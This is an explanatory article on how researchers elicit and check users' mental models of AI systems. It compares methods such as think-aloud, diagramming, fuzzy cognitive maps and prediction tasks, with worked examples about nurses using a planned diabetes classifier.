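Berry and Broadbent's pattern is better evidence because practice improved one measure and instruction improved the other. That is hard to explain if both measured the same knowledge with some error. Buchner and colleagues' objection still applies, though, so the questions and the control task would have to cover the same situations.

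A researcher could settle much of this for an AI with a mock-up of the kind that Schrills and Franke proposed. If the mock-up followed a known rule about mealtimes, the researcher could tell half the nurses the rule and let the other half learn it from examples, then ask all of them to draw a diagram and make predictions for new patients.

- If the diagrams leave out mealtimes even among nurses who have just heard the rule and can still repeat it, diagramming is missing something that people can state.
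- If both groups predict well but only the nurses who heard the rule draw it, the two methods are probably capturing different kinds of knowledge.
- If the nurses who heard the rule draw it correctly but predict badly, they can state the rule without being able to apply it.

As in other prediction tasks, the new patients should include some whom the mock-up gets wrong.

### Why researchers use the methods they do

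*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the review of 88 studies, found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on a theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true of studies of predictive and explainable AI, and of self-driving and driver-assistance systems.

The review also found that some studies aim to evaluate what people understand about one system, while others aim to bring out lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as what people think voice assistants do with recordings. A test of how well nurses predict the diabetes classifier's output belongs to the first group. If patients describe how they think medical AI works in general, there may be no single reference model to compare their answers with, so a percentage of correct beliefs would make little sense.

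Evans and colleagues' result makes it a bigger problem that researchers choose methods out of habit. Suppose researchers on cars usually interview drivers, while researchers on explainable AI usually give prediction tests. If drivers seem to have detailed but inaccurate mental models and users of classifiers seem to have sparse but accurate ones, the difference could come entirely from the methods. More studies of the same kind would not reveal this. A few researchers would have to use both methods on both systems.

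Even results from the same method can be hard to compare. *How analyzing mental maps fail*, a research note from 2022, applied several common analyses to causal maps from 30 graduate students who had studied a complex social and environmental problem. The analyses gave inconsistent results and often missed variation between the maps. Researchers should therefore publish the maps as well as the scores, so that others can analyse them differently later.

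The review sets out nine guidelines for choosing and using methods more deliberately. Sanchez and colleagues also plan to have participants at their workshop practise in pairs, with one eliciting the other's mental model of a coding agent or an image generator. The elicitor can choose between several methods, and the organisers will archive the results of those who agree. The exercise would be even more useful if each pair tried two methods on the same person.

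### The costs

Rich data can take a lot of time, which is easy to overlook when planning a study. UX Magazine's *measuring users mental models* recommends think-aloud for quick usability studies and says that more formal methods need planning in advance. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that transcribing and analysing think-aloud sessions takes a long time. The time needed depends on how detailed the analysis is. A designer who listens to five people and notes the obvious misunderstandings can finish in a day, but a researcher who wants two coders to label every segment may need weeks.

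More structure doesn't reliably reduce the participant's effort either. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004), in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared eliciting causal maps by having people judge the relation between every pair of concepts with having them draw the map freehand. Judging pairs produced more elaborate maps, but people found it harder, less engaging and less representative of what they thought.

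Fuzzy cognitive maps should be interpreted with caution because they often rely on people judging every pair of concepts. Considering every pair may help people remember links they would have left out of a drawing, which adds useful detail. But people may also invent links because the form has a space for them, which makes the map misleading.

The table compares five methods. A dagger marks entries based on *Measures for explainable AI*, which doesn't cover fuzzy cognitive maps. The other entries come from studies of each method and involve some judgement.

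| | Think-aloud | Spoken rationales | Diagramming | Fuzzy cognitive maps | Prediction tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Thoughts as they occur, often in rich detail† | Reasons people give for an action | Concepts and many kinds of relation† | Causal links with a direction, sign and strength | What users expect in particular cases |
| Effort for the participant | Low after some practice, though the task takes longer | Moderate, with a pause after each action | Moderate, since a map can take time to draw† | High if people judge every pair | Low for each case, but a good test needs many |
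| Analysis time | Long† | Long if coders work through every reason | Moderate, mostly spent matching propositions | Short for one run, longer with checks of the settings | Short for scores, longer for written reasons† |
| Structure the researcher imposes | Very little | Some, since every action needs a reason | Moderate, and more with a supplied list of concepts | A lot, since every link must be causal and have a weight | A lot, since the researcher picks the cases† |
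| Ease of comparing people | Low | Low, unless everybody explains the same actions | Moderate, and better with supplied concepts | High with the same concepts and settings | High with the same cases |
| Main threat to validity | People leave out automatic steps and go quiet when the work is hard | People make up plausible reasons, or think differently because they have to explain | A missing link may mean disbelief, ignorance or forgetfulness | The format or the settings may produce the result | People can be right for the wrong reasons |

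Think-aloud and prediction tasks complement each other best because they have different weaknesses. People can act on a belief in a prediction task even if they have never put it into words, and a think-aloud transcript can show that a correct prediction came from medical knowledge rather than from understanding the AI. Diagramming and fuzzy cognitive maps overlap more, so using both with the same person adds less for the time it takes.

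*Measures for explainable AI* also lists quicker methods that could serve as a second check. In a nearest-neighbour task, users pick the explanation or diagram closest to what they believe. This is quick, but people may overestimate how well they understand the system, and they can pick only from what the researcher offers. In a glitch-detector task, users look for mistakes in an explanation. A researcher could give nurses a short account of the diabetes classifier that wrongly lists the patient's surname as an input and see who objects. Nurses who don't object may believe the account or may have read it carelessly, so it helps to include an obvious mistake as well, such as a claim that the classifier uses the patient's shoe size.

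### Ten people, then performance alone?

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends more than one method of elicitation, because people who do well on one task may not do well on another. To save time, it suggests giving the tasks to a representative group of only 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of their mental models aligns with their performance, later studies might measure performance alone as a surrogate for the mental models.

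A group of this size is quite good at revealing common beliefs. If a share p of the target user group holds some misconception, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants holds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A study with 12 participants has a 93% chance of including at least one person who holds a misconception shared by a fifth of users, and a 46% chance for a misconception shared by a twentieth. A small study will therefore find most of the common misconceptions and miss many of the rare ones, if its methods reveal what participants believe.

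It is far too small to show that mental models and performance align. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r in a group of n people is

tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) )

If 12 people show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be almost nonexistent or very strong. With 50 people, the interval would run from 0.39 to 0.75, which is a more reasonable basis for dropping elicitation from later studies. A small study can also miss a real relationship. With 12 people, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time. The clinicians' fuzzy cognitive maps, which broadly matched their reliance on the COVID-19 classifier, came from a group nearly as small.

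Even if task performance correlates strongly with the quality of users' mental models, the correlation may not hold when conditions change. For example, nurses with better mental models of a classifier might catch more of its errors. If the hospital then tells everyone to repeat any borderline blood test, the nurses will catch more errors without understanding the classifier any better. A researcher who uses performance as a surrogate would wrongly credit the latest explanation with improving their mental models. Performance can also lead researchers to underestimate understanding. In Rismani and colleagues' writing-assistant study, the people who understood the assistant better wrote letters with more grammatical errors.

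The surrogate is most likely to fail when researchers compare different kinds of explanation, which many of them want to do. It is safer when the system, task and explanations stay the same and only the participants are new. Even then, Berry and Broadbent's experiments are a reason for caution. *Measures for explainable AI* itself cites their 1988 paper to show that operators can perform well with limited or incorrect understanding.

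Researchers also have to look beyond the total performance score to find out what to fix. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models, in addition to what they say. The avionics researchers took a similar approach when they analysed sequences of actions. For the diabetes classifier, software could log which parts of a patient's file a nurse opens before she accepts or overrules the answer. If she checks the time of the request whenever a reading is high, she probably thinks the time matters. The log doesn't show whether she expects a recent meal to make the classifier more or less likely to answer "diabetic", so somebody still has to ask her.

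A sensible compromise is to give every participant the prediction task and also elicit mental models from a small random group in each study. Before the prediction task, that group could think aloud while looking at a few files and draw how they think the classifier works. This extra work may teach them something about the classifier, so the researcher should compare their prediction scores with everyone else's.

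## What can be checked with intended users before a system is built

A prediction task needs an AI with output to predict. Until the diabetes classifier is built, a nurse can't be right or wrong about what it does after lunch, whatever elicitation method researchers use. Researchers still want to learn what they can early, because changing a plan is much cheaper than changing a finished product.

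A nurse who will use a planned diabetes classifier already has a mental model of diagnosing diabetes, which researchers can compare with medical knowledge. She probably also has expectations of the classifier, perhaps from using other software, which they can compare with the specification. They can show her a mock-up of an explanation to find out how she interprets it. But none of this measures how accurately she will understand the finished classifier, which may behave in ways that even its designers didn't expect.

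### Starting from an existing app

Eiband, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, developed a procedure for deciding what a system should explain to its users. They worked with the staff of Freeletics, a fitness app that writes personal training plans. A plan depends on the user's profile, her past training, other users' data and a fitness level that the app infers, but she can't see how the app arrives at it. Forty people took part in the research altogether. Eiband (2019), in *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems*, her dissertation, describes five stages:

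1. **Expert model.** People who know the algorithm set out its main steps and features, as an ideal version of what a user could know.
2. **User model.** The researchers find out what users currently believe, combine their beliefs into one model and record where it departs from the experts'.
3. **Target model.** Users look at the differences and choose the information they find most relevant, interesting and helpful, in the amount of detail they prefer.
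4. **Prototypes.** Designers try out ways of presenting this information that suit the app and follow the company's design rules.
5. **Test.** The researchers elicit users' mental models again, this time with the prototype, and compare them with the target model. If the two differ, the designers go back to stage 4.

The methods included think-aloud sessions and drawing tasks. The new design used text and animations to explain things like the user's performance level, and was meant to help people train more efficiently and avoid injuries.

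At stage 2, Freeletics users described an app they could already open on their phones, since only the explanations were new. Nurses asked about a classifier that nobody has built can only describe what they expect. Those expectations are worth knowing, but a wrong guess about a product they have never seen is not a misunderstanding.

The target model is prescriptive in Carroll and Olson's sense, because it sets out what users should know. Letting users choose its contents helps exclude details that nobody wants, but it less reliably includes those that matter for safety. A Freeletics user might find it boring to learn how the app infers her fitness level, although a wrong inference could give her a plan that is too hard. Somebody who knows about sports injuries should be able to add items that users didn't pick.

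The final test also compares users' mental models with the target model instead of the algorithm, so a user could match the target perfectly and still not know what next week's plan will contain. Eiband and her colleagues also had to treat the app as a "snapshot" with fixed behaviour to get a stable reference model. This leaves out how the plans change as the app collects more data.

*How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) describes how two other researchers, Tsai and Brusilovsky, applied the procedure to a social recommender system. They surveyed 14 people for the user model and ran an experiment with 15 for the target model. They then designed 25 interfaces for five kinds of recommendation and evaluated them to select the best.

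Chazette and colleagues also interviewed 19 software professionals from seven companies, who drew up a process for developing explainable software at an imaginary maker of self-driving cars. All 19 recommended involving users. Chazette and colleagues conclude that the activities they recommend are feasible in industry, but nobody in the study had to carry them out to a deadline, so it is fairer to say that they sound feasible to people in industry.

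### Starting from the work itself

Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, started at an earlier stage, with a job that people still did by hand. Inspectors examine aircraft engine parts for damage and decide whether each part can go back into service. An industrial project aims to automate some of this work, and the researchers wanted to know what the AI would have to explain.

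The researchers spent 43 hours on fieldwork with 11 inspectors, through 11 observations, 26 interviews and six field experiments. Inspectors thought aloud during some of the observations. The researchers used the fieldwork to draw a flow chart of the job. An inspector finds a defect, locates it on the part, identifies its type, measures it, compares it with the rules, and decides whether it is acceptable, acceptable after a repair, or unacceptable.

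The researchers focused on identifying the type of defect because they expected the AI to take over that step. The type matters because a defect may be acceptable when another with the same depth and width is not.

Inspectors relied on knowledge of what each type of defect is like and why its location matters. A nick, for example, pushes up material along its edge, while a dent usually doesn't, and inspectors may run a stylus over the metal to feel the difference. Location matters because the same damage can be acceptable in one zone of a fan blade and unacceptable in another, and because it helps inspectors work out the cause.

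Cabour and colleagues turned this knowledge into requirements for the explanations:

| What inspectors know or do | What the AI should show them |
|---|---|
| They recognise a defect by its attributes | The attributes that led to the classification |
| They have to tell similar defects apart, such as nicks and dents | Why it chose one type and not the other |
| They judge a defect by its zone and infer its cause from its position | The zone, and a picture of the part with the defect highlighted |

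They then put everything into a chart with a column for each step of the job. Each column lists what inspectors do at that step, what they need to know, what the screen will show, and which algorithms will supply it. This makes it harder for designers to add an explanation simply because the software can produce one.

The fieldwork is good evidence of what inspectors pay attention to, but it doesn't show that the explanations help, which Cabour and colleagues leave to later studies. Some of the detail about defects came from company documents and the head of inspectors, so it may more accurately describe how inspectors are supposed to classify damage than how they do it in practice, such as late in a long shift.

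A researcher can test whether a mental model of the task has predictive validity before any AI is built. Suppose inspectors say they tell nicks from dents by feeling for raised material. The researcher could give them a set of damaged parts that includes some awkward cases, such as a dent with a slightly raised edge in a zone where nicks are common. If they nearly always call the damage a nick when they can feel raised material and a dent when they can't, the elicited attribute predicts their decisions. If they go by the zone instead, the mental model needs correcting.

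The sample explanation in the paper shows how a requirement can be dropped before it reaches the interface. It uses SHAP to colour the pixels that count for and against a classification in a photo from a database of steel defects. The colours show where the classifier found its evidence, but not that the metal there is raised, which an inspector would want to know when deciding between a nick and a dent. Asking inspectors what the red dots in the picture mean would probably reveal this problem in an afternoon.

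Automation will also change the job that the researchers studied. Cabour and colleagues point out that inspectors will no longer have to search the parts for damage themselves. An inspector who no longer uses a stylus may wonder whether a camera can detect raised metal at all, a question she had no reason to ask during the fieldwork.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a similar approach for an AI that identifies fake reviews. Designers first describe users' mental model of the task, then build explanations from concepts that match users' rules of thumb, and finally test whether the explanations achieve their purpose. A familiar explanation may convince users for the wrong reason. Shoppers who believe that fake reviews are full of exclamation marks will think an explanation that mentions them is sensible, even if the AI relied on something else. The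 test should therefore include reviews that the AI and the rule of thumb classify differently.

### From a few interviews to a whole user group

A handful of inspectors may represent a small workforce quite well, but a diabetes classifier could have thousands of users, and a handful of them may not represent the rest. Researchers who write public warnings about hazards have the same problem. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe a way to deal with it, the "mental models approach", in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*.

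The method starts with an expert diagram of what influences the risk. For the classifier, clinicians and developers would draw how glucose, meals, the time of the request and the planned rules lead to a diagnosis. Researchers then hold open-ended interviews with a small number of people. They begin with a broad prompt such as "Tell me what you think this program will do", follow up on whatever the person mentions, and save direct questions for the end. Coders compare the answers with the expert diagram and record any beliefs it doesn't include.

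The researchers then give a larger sample of people a questionnaire, with statements based on what people said in the interviews. They use the results to draft a leaflet or explanation that concentrates on the gaps and mistakes that matter. Experts check the draft, and the researchers test it with readers.

Morgan and Fischhoff's group used this approach to study beliefs about radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses. Some people thought that radon contaminates a house permanently, but it decays within days, and householders can usually fix the problem. People who think nothing can be done have little reason to test, and a leaflet that only describes the danger won't change their minds. An expert who wrote the leaflet without interviewing anyone might never have thought to mention that the contamination isn't permanent.

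Most studies of AI users leave out the questionnaire. Suppose three of 12 nurses interviewed expect the classifier to read their written notes about each patient. That is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%, so the belief could be uncommon or held by a majority. If 75 of 300 nurses express it in a questionnaire, the interval narrows to between 20% and 30%.

A larger sample doesn't correct for poor recruitment, and 300 volunteers from one keen hospital may be less informative than 100 nurses picked at random from the staff lists of ten. It also doesn't stop people from agreeing with whatever they read. The questionnaire should therefore include a few statements that nobody made in the interviews but that sound about as plausible. If 8% of nurses agree with those, the researcher can make a rough correction:

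share who hold the belief = (share who agree − share who agree with invented statements) / (1 − share who agree with invented statements)

With the figures above, this gives (0.25 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 18%. The correction assumes that nurses without the belief are as likely to agree with the real statement as with the invented ones. This is only approximately true, but the corrected figure is still a better estimate than the raw 25%.

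Questionnaires of this kind are practical before a technology is widely available. Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024), in *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, carried one out for a European project on self-driving technology. The wording has to make clear that people are being asked what they expect. "I would expect the classifier to read my notes" does this better than "The classifier reads nurses' notes", which sounds like a fact about an existing product. The researchers should also keep a copy of the specification they used, because a nurse's wrong answer may become correct if the developers later decide to include the notes.

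### Whether a mapping tool suits the people who will use it

A questionnaire or a diagram can fail because people can't manage the format. Some patients who will use a diabetes classifier at home read with difficulty, and many have never drawn a diagram with arrows.

Van den Broek and colleagues designed M-Tool, a mapping program introduced in 2021, for such people. It gives spoken instructions and shows the concepts as pictures, which people join with arrows, using thicker arrows for stronger influences. Fishers on Lake Victoria in Tanzania used it to show what they thought affected the number of fish.

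Pictures avoid the problem of reading, but people can misread them too. A plate and fork might mean "recent meal" to the researcher and "diet" to the patient. An arrow from the plate to blood glucose would then show the effect of the last meal to the researcher, but of years of eating habits to the patient. The researcher can check for this by showing each picture on its own and asking what it means.

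A mapping program that suits fishers may not suit diabetic patients, so researchers have to test it on the target user group. One way is to read people a short account of an imaginary machine, have them repeat it, and then have them use the program to map how the machine works. If 18 of 20 patients can repeat the account but only nine can map it, half of those who know how the machine works will look as if they don't. If the failures are mostly among older patients, a study of the real classifier might mistake their trouble with the program for a misunderstanding of AI.

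### Mock-ups and hidden operators

A mock-up gives people something more definite to react to than a description, and it can be very simple. Hein and colleagues compared explanations in text and graphs using only a few screens from a weather app and a sleep app. If an AI has a few fixed rules, a short script can simulate it, as in the rule-choosing test that Schrills and Franke proposed.

If a system is too complicated to simulate with a script, for instance because it has to hold a conversation, researchers can run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the AI. For example, a nurse types a question about a patient and receives an answer that she believes comes from the classifier, but a colleague of the researcher writes it in the next room.

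In a Wizard of Oz study, the wizard, who secretly plays the part of the system, needs written rules for answering. Without them, the researcher has no definite reference model to compare with the nurse's beliefs. A second person can later apply the same rules to the recorded questions to see how often the wizard followed them. The wizard also has to avoid seeming too human. If he notices that a patient is frightened and softens his answer, the nurse will learn to expect tact that the real system may lack. Afterwards, the researcher should tell participants about the deception and ask whether they had suspected it.

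A language model could replace the wizard and answer faster, but the nurse may then learn how the language model behaves instead of how the planned classifier would.

In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) used Eiband's procedure to design explanations for self-driving cars, and came close to a Wizard of Oz study. They interviewed eight people to build their models of autonomous driving. Experts divided the car's work into perceiving, deliberating and acting, and thought a picture of its surroundings would be enough for most users. In a separate questionnaire, 20 people also preferred such a picture to text, speech, statistics, camera images and sensor data.

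Sixteen people then sat in a driving simulator. The researchers told them they were in an autonomous car, but a supervisor controlled the simulation. To make the ride realistic, participants watched a video and counted the people in it. In one scene, the car slowed down in a forest because of a deer behind a tree. In the other, it stopped at a green light because it had received word of an approaching emergency vehicle.

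After each scene, participants said what had happened. They then saw a mock explanation on a tablet, a drawing of the scene with nine components, such as the objects the car had recognised, their expected movements, the planned route and the sensors' range. Participants removed the components they didn't need and described the scene again.

The researchers graded each description on a three-level scale of situation awareness. A participant reached the first level by noticing the deer or the change in speed, the second by connecting them, and the third by realising that the deer might run into the road. Participants reached significantly higher levels after seeing the explanation (p = 0.0001). They found the recognised objects and their predicted movements most important, and chose the sensor symbols least often.

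The result shows that people could understand the drawing, which is useful to know before building the real display, but it is weak evidence that they understood the car. The explanation contained the answer to the question they had just failed, and no group answered twice without seeing it. A harder test would add a third scene, with no explanation, where the car brakes for a new reason and participants have to say what it might have detected. The mock-up's explanations were also always correct. A real car will sometimes mark a deer that isn't there, and people who have seen only correct explanations won't have learned to doubt them.

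The study also shows how much judgement goes into a target model, since another team could reasonably have made different choices from the same data. Wiegand and colleagues kept sensors in the target model because many participants had mentioned them when describing how autonomous cars work, even though participants had little use for the sensor symbols. They left out three elements that both users and experts had mentioned, including maps.

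Trust is a poor substitute for these questions about understanding. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had 30 people choose a meal with a prototype that recommended food. Ten saw real explanations, ten saw none, and ten saw placebic ones, which contain a "because" but add no information. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With ten people per group, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations, so this one may have missed some advantage of the real explanations. Even so, a designer who shows nurses a mock explanation and hears that they trust it has learned very little about whether they understood it.

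### Approving a map and acting on it

Many projects end this stage by asking users to approve their own maps. This catches misquotations, but users may also approve a link they never drew, just as people in Johansson's experiment justified choosing a face they hadn't chosen. A researcher can measure how often this happens by changing one link in each map before showing it. If eight of 20 nurses don't notice, the group's approval is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate than it seems. The researcher should tell them about the changed link afterwards and let them correct the map.

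In *Investigation of Artificial Mental Models for Healthcare AI Systems*, Janzen, Maass and Saxena draw on an older distinction between "espoused theories", which people say they believe, and "theories in use", which show in what they do. Users' approval reflects their espoused theories, but Janzen and colleagues consider theories in use more interesting because a mental model is supposed to explain behaviour.

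Researchers plan to test a computer model of what a patient believes about her recovery from a knee or hip operation. The patient and the model will each predict how much a therapy session will hurt and how well the therapy will go, and the researchers will compare both predictions with what happens. If the model's predictions match the patient's, it has captured her expectations. A model that predicts her pain better than she does may be accurate about recovery but represent her beliefs poorly.

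Janzen and colleagues plan to begin with posts from online forums and answers from a language model that plays a patient after surgery. These are an easy source of first guesses, but checking one simulated patient against another wouldn't validate those guesses, so intended users have to take part.

For the diabetes classifier, researchers can use written cases to test a nurse's map of the task. Her map might show that a recent meal makes her take a high glucose reading less seriously. The researchers give her two cases that differ only in when the patient last ate, with several others in between so that she doesn't notice the pair. If her diagnosis changes in the direction the map implies, the link is part of how she diagnoses patients.

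A nurse's diagnoses should also be compared with the predictions of a colleague's map. If her own map predicts 16 of her 20 diagnoses and a randomly chosen colleague's map predicts 15, both maps mostly describe what nurses learn in training. Such maps may be all a designer needs, but they don't justify tailoring explanations to each nurse.

The table shows how these checks apply to three methods before the classifier exists.

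| | Diagramming | Spoken rationales | Fuzzy cognitive maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nurse can approve | That the concepts and links are the ones she meant | That the transcript and the coder's summary are fair | That each link has the right direction, sign and strength |
| What others can check | Clinicians compare links about the task with medical knowledge, and developers compare her expectations with the specification | A second coder works from the same recording, and other nurses say whether they would give the same reason | Clinicians check the causal links, and the researcher checks whether the conclusions hold under other reasonable settings |
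| What would show that it predicts behaviour | She opens the parts of a patient's file that she drew | Her decision changes when the researcher changes the detail that she gave as her reason | Her judgement of new cases moves in the direction that the simulation predicts |
| What has to wait | Whether her links match how the classifier works | Whether her reasons for the AI's answers are the real ones | Whether the map predicts how she will rely on the classifier |

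To prepare for the last row, researchers can use each nurse's map to predict how she will use the classifier, and write the predictions down before it arrives. They might predict, for example, that she will overrule it whenever a patient has just eaten. They can then seal the predictions until they have watched her use it for a month. If they write the predictions afterwards, it will be very easy for them to believe they had expected what she did.
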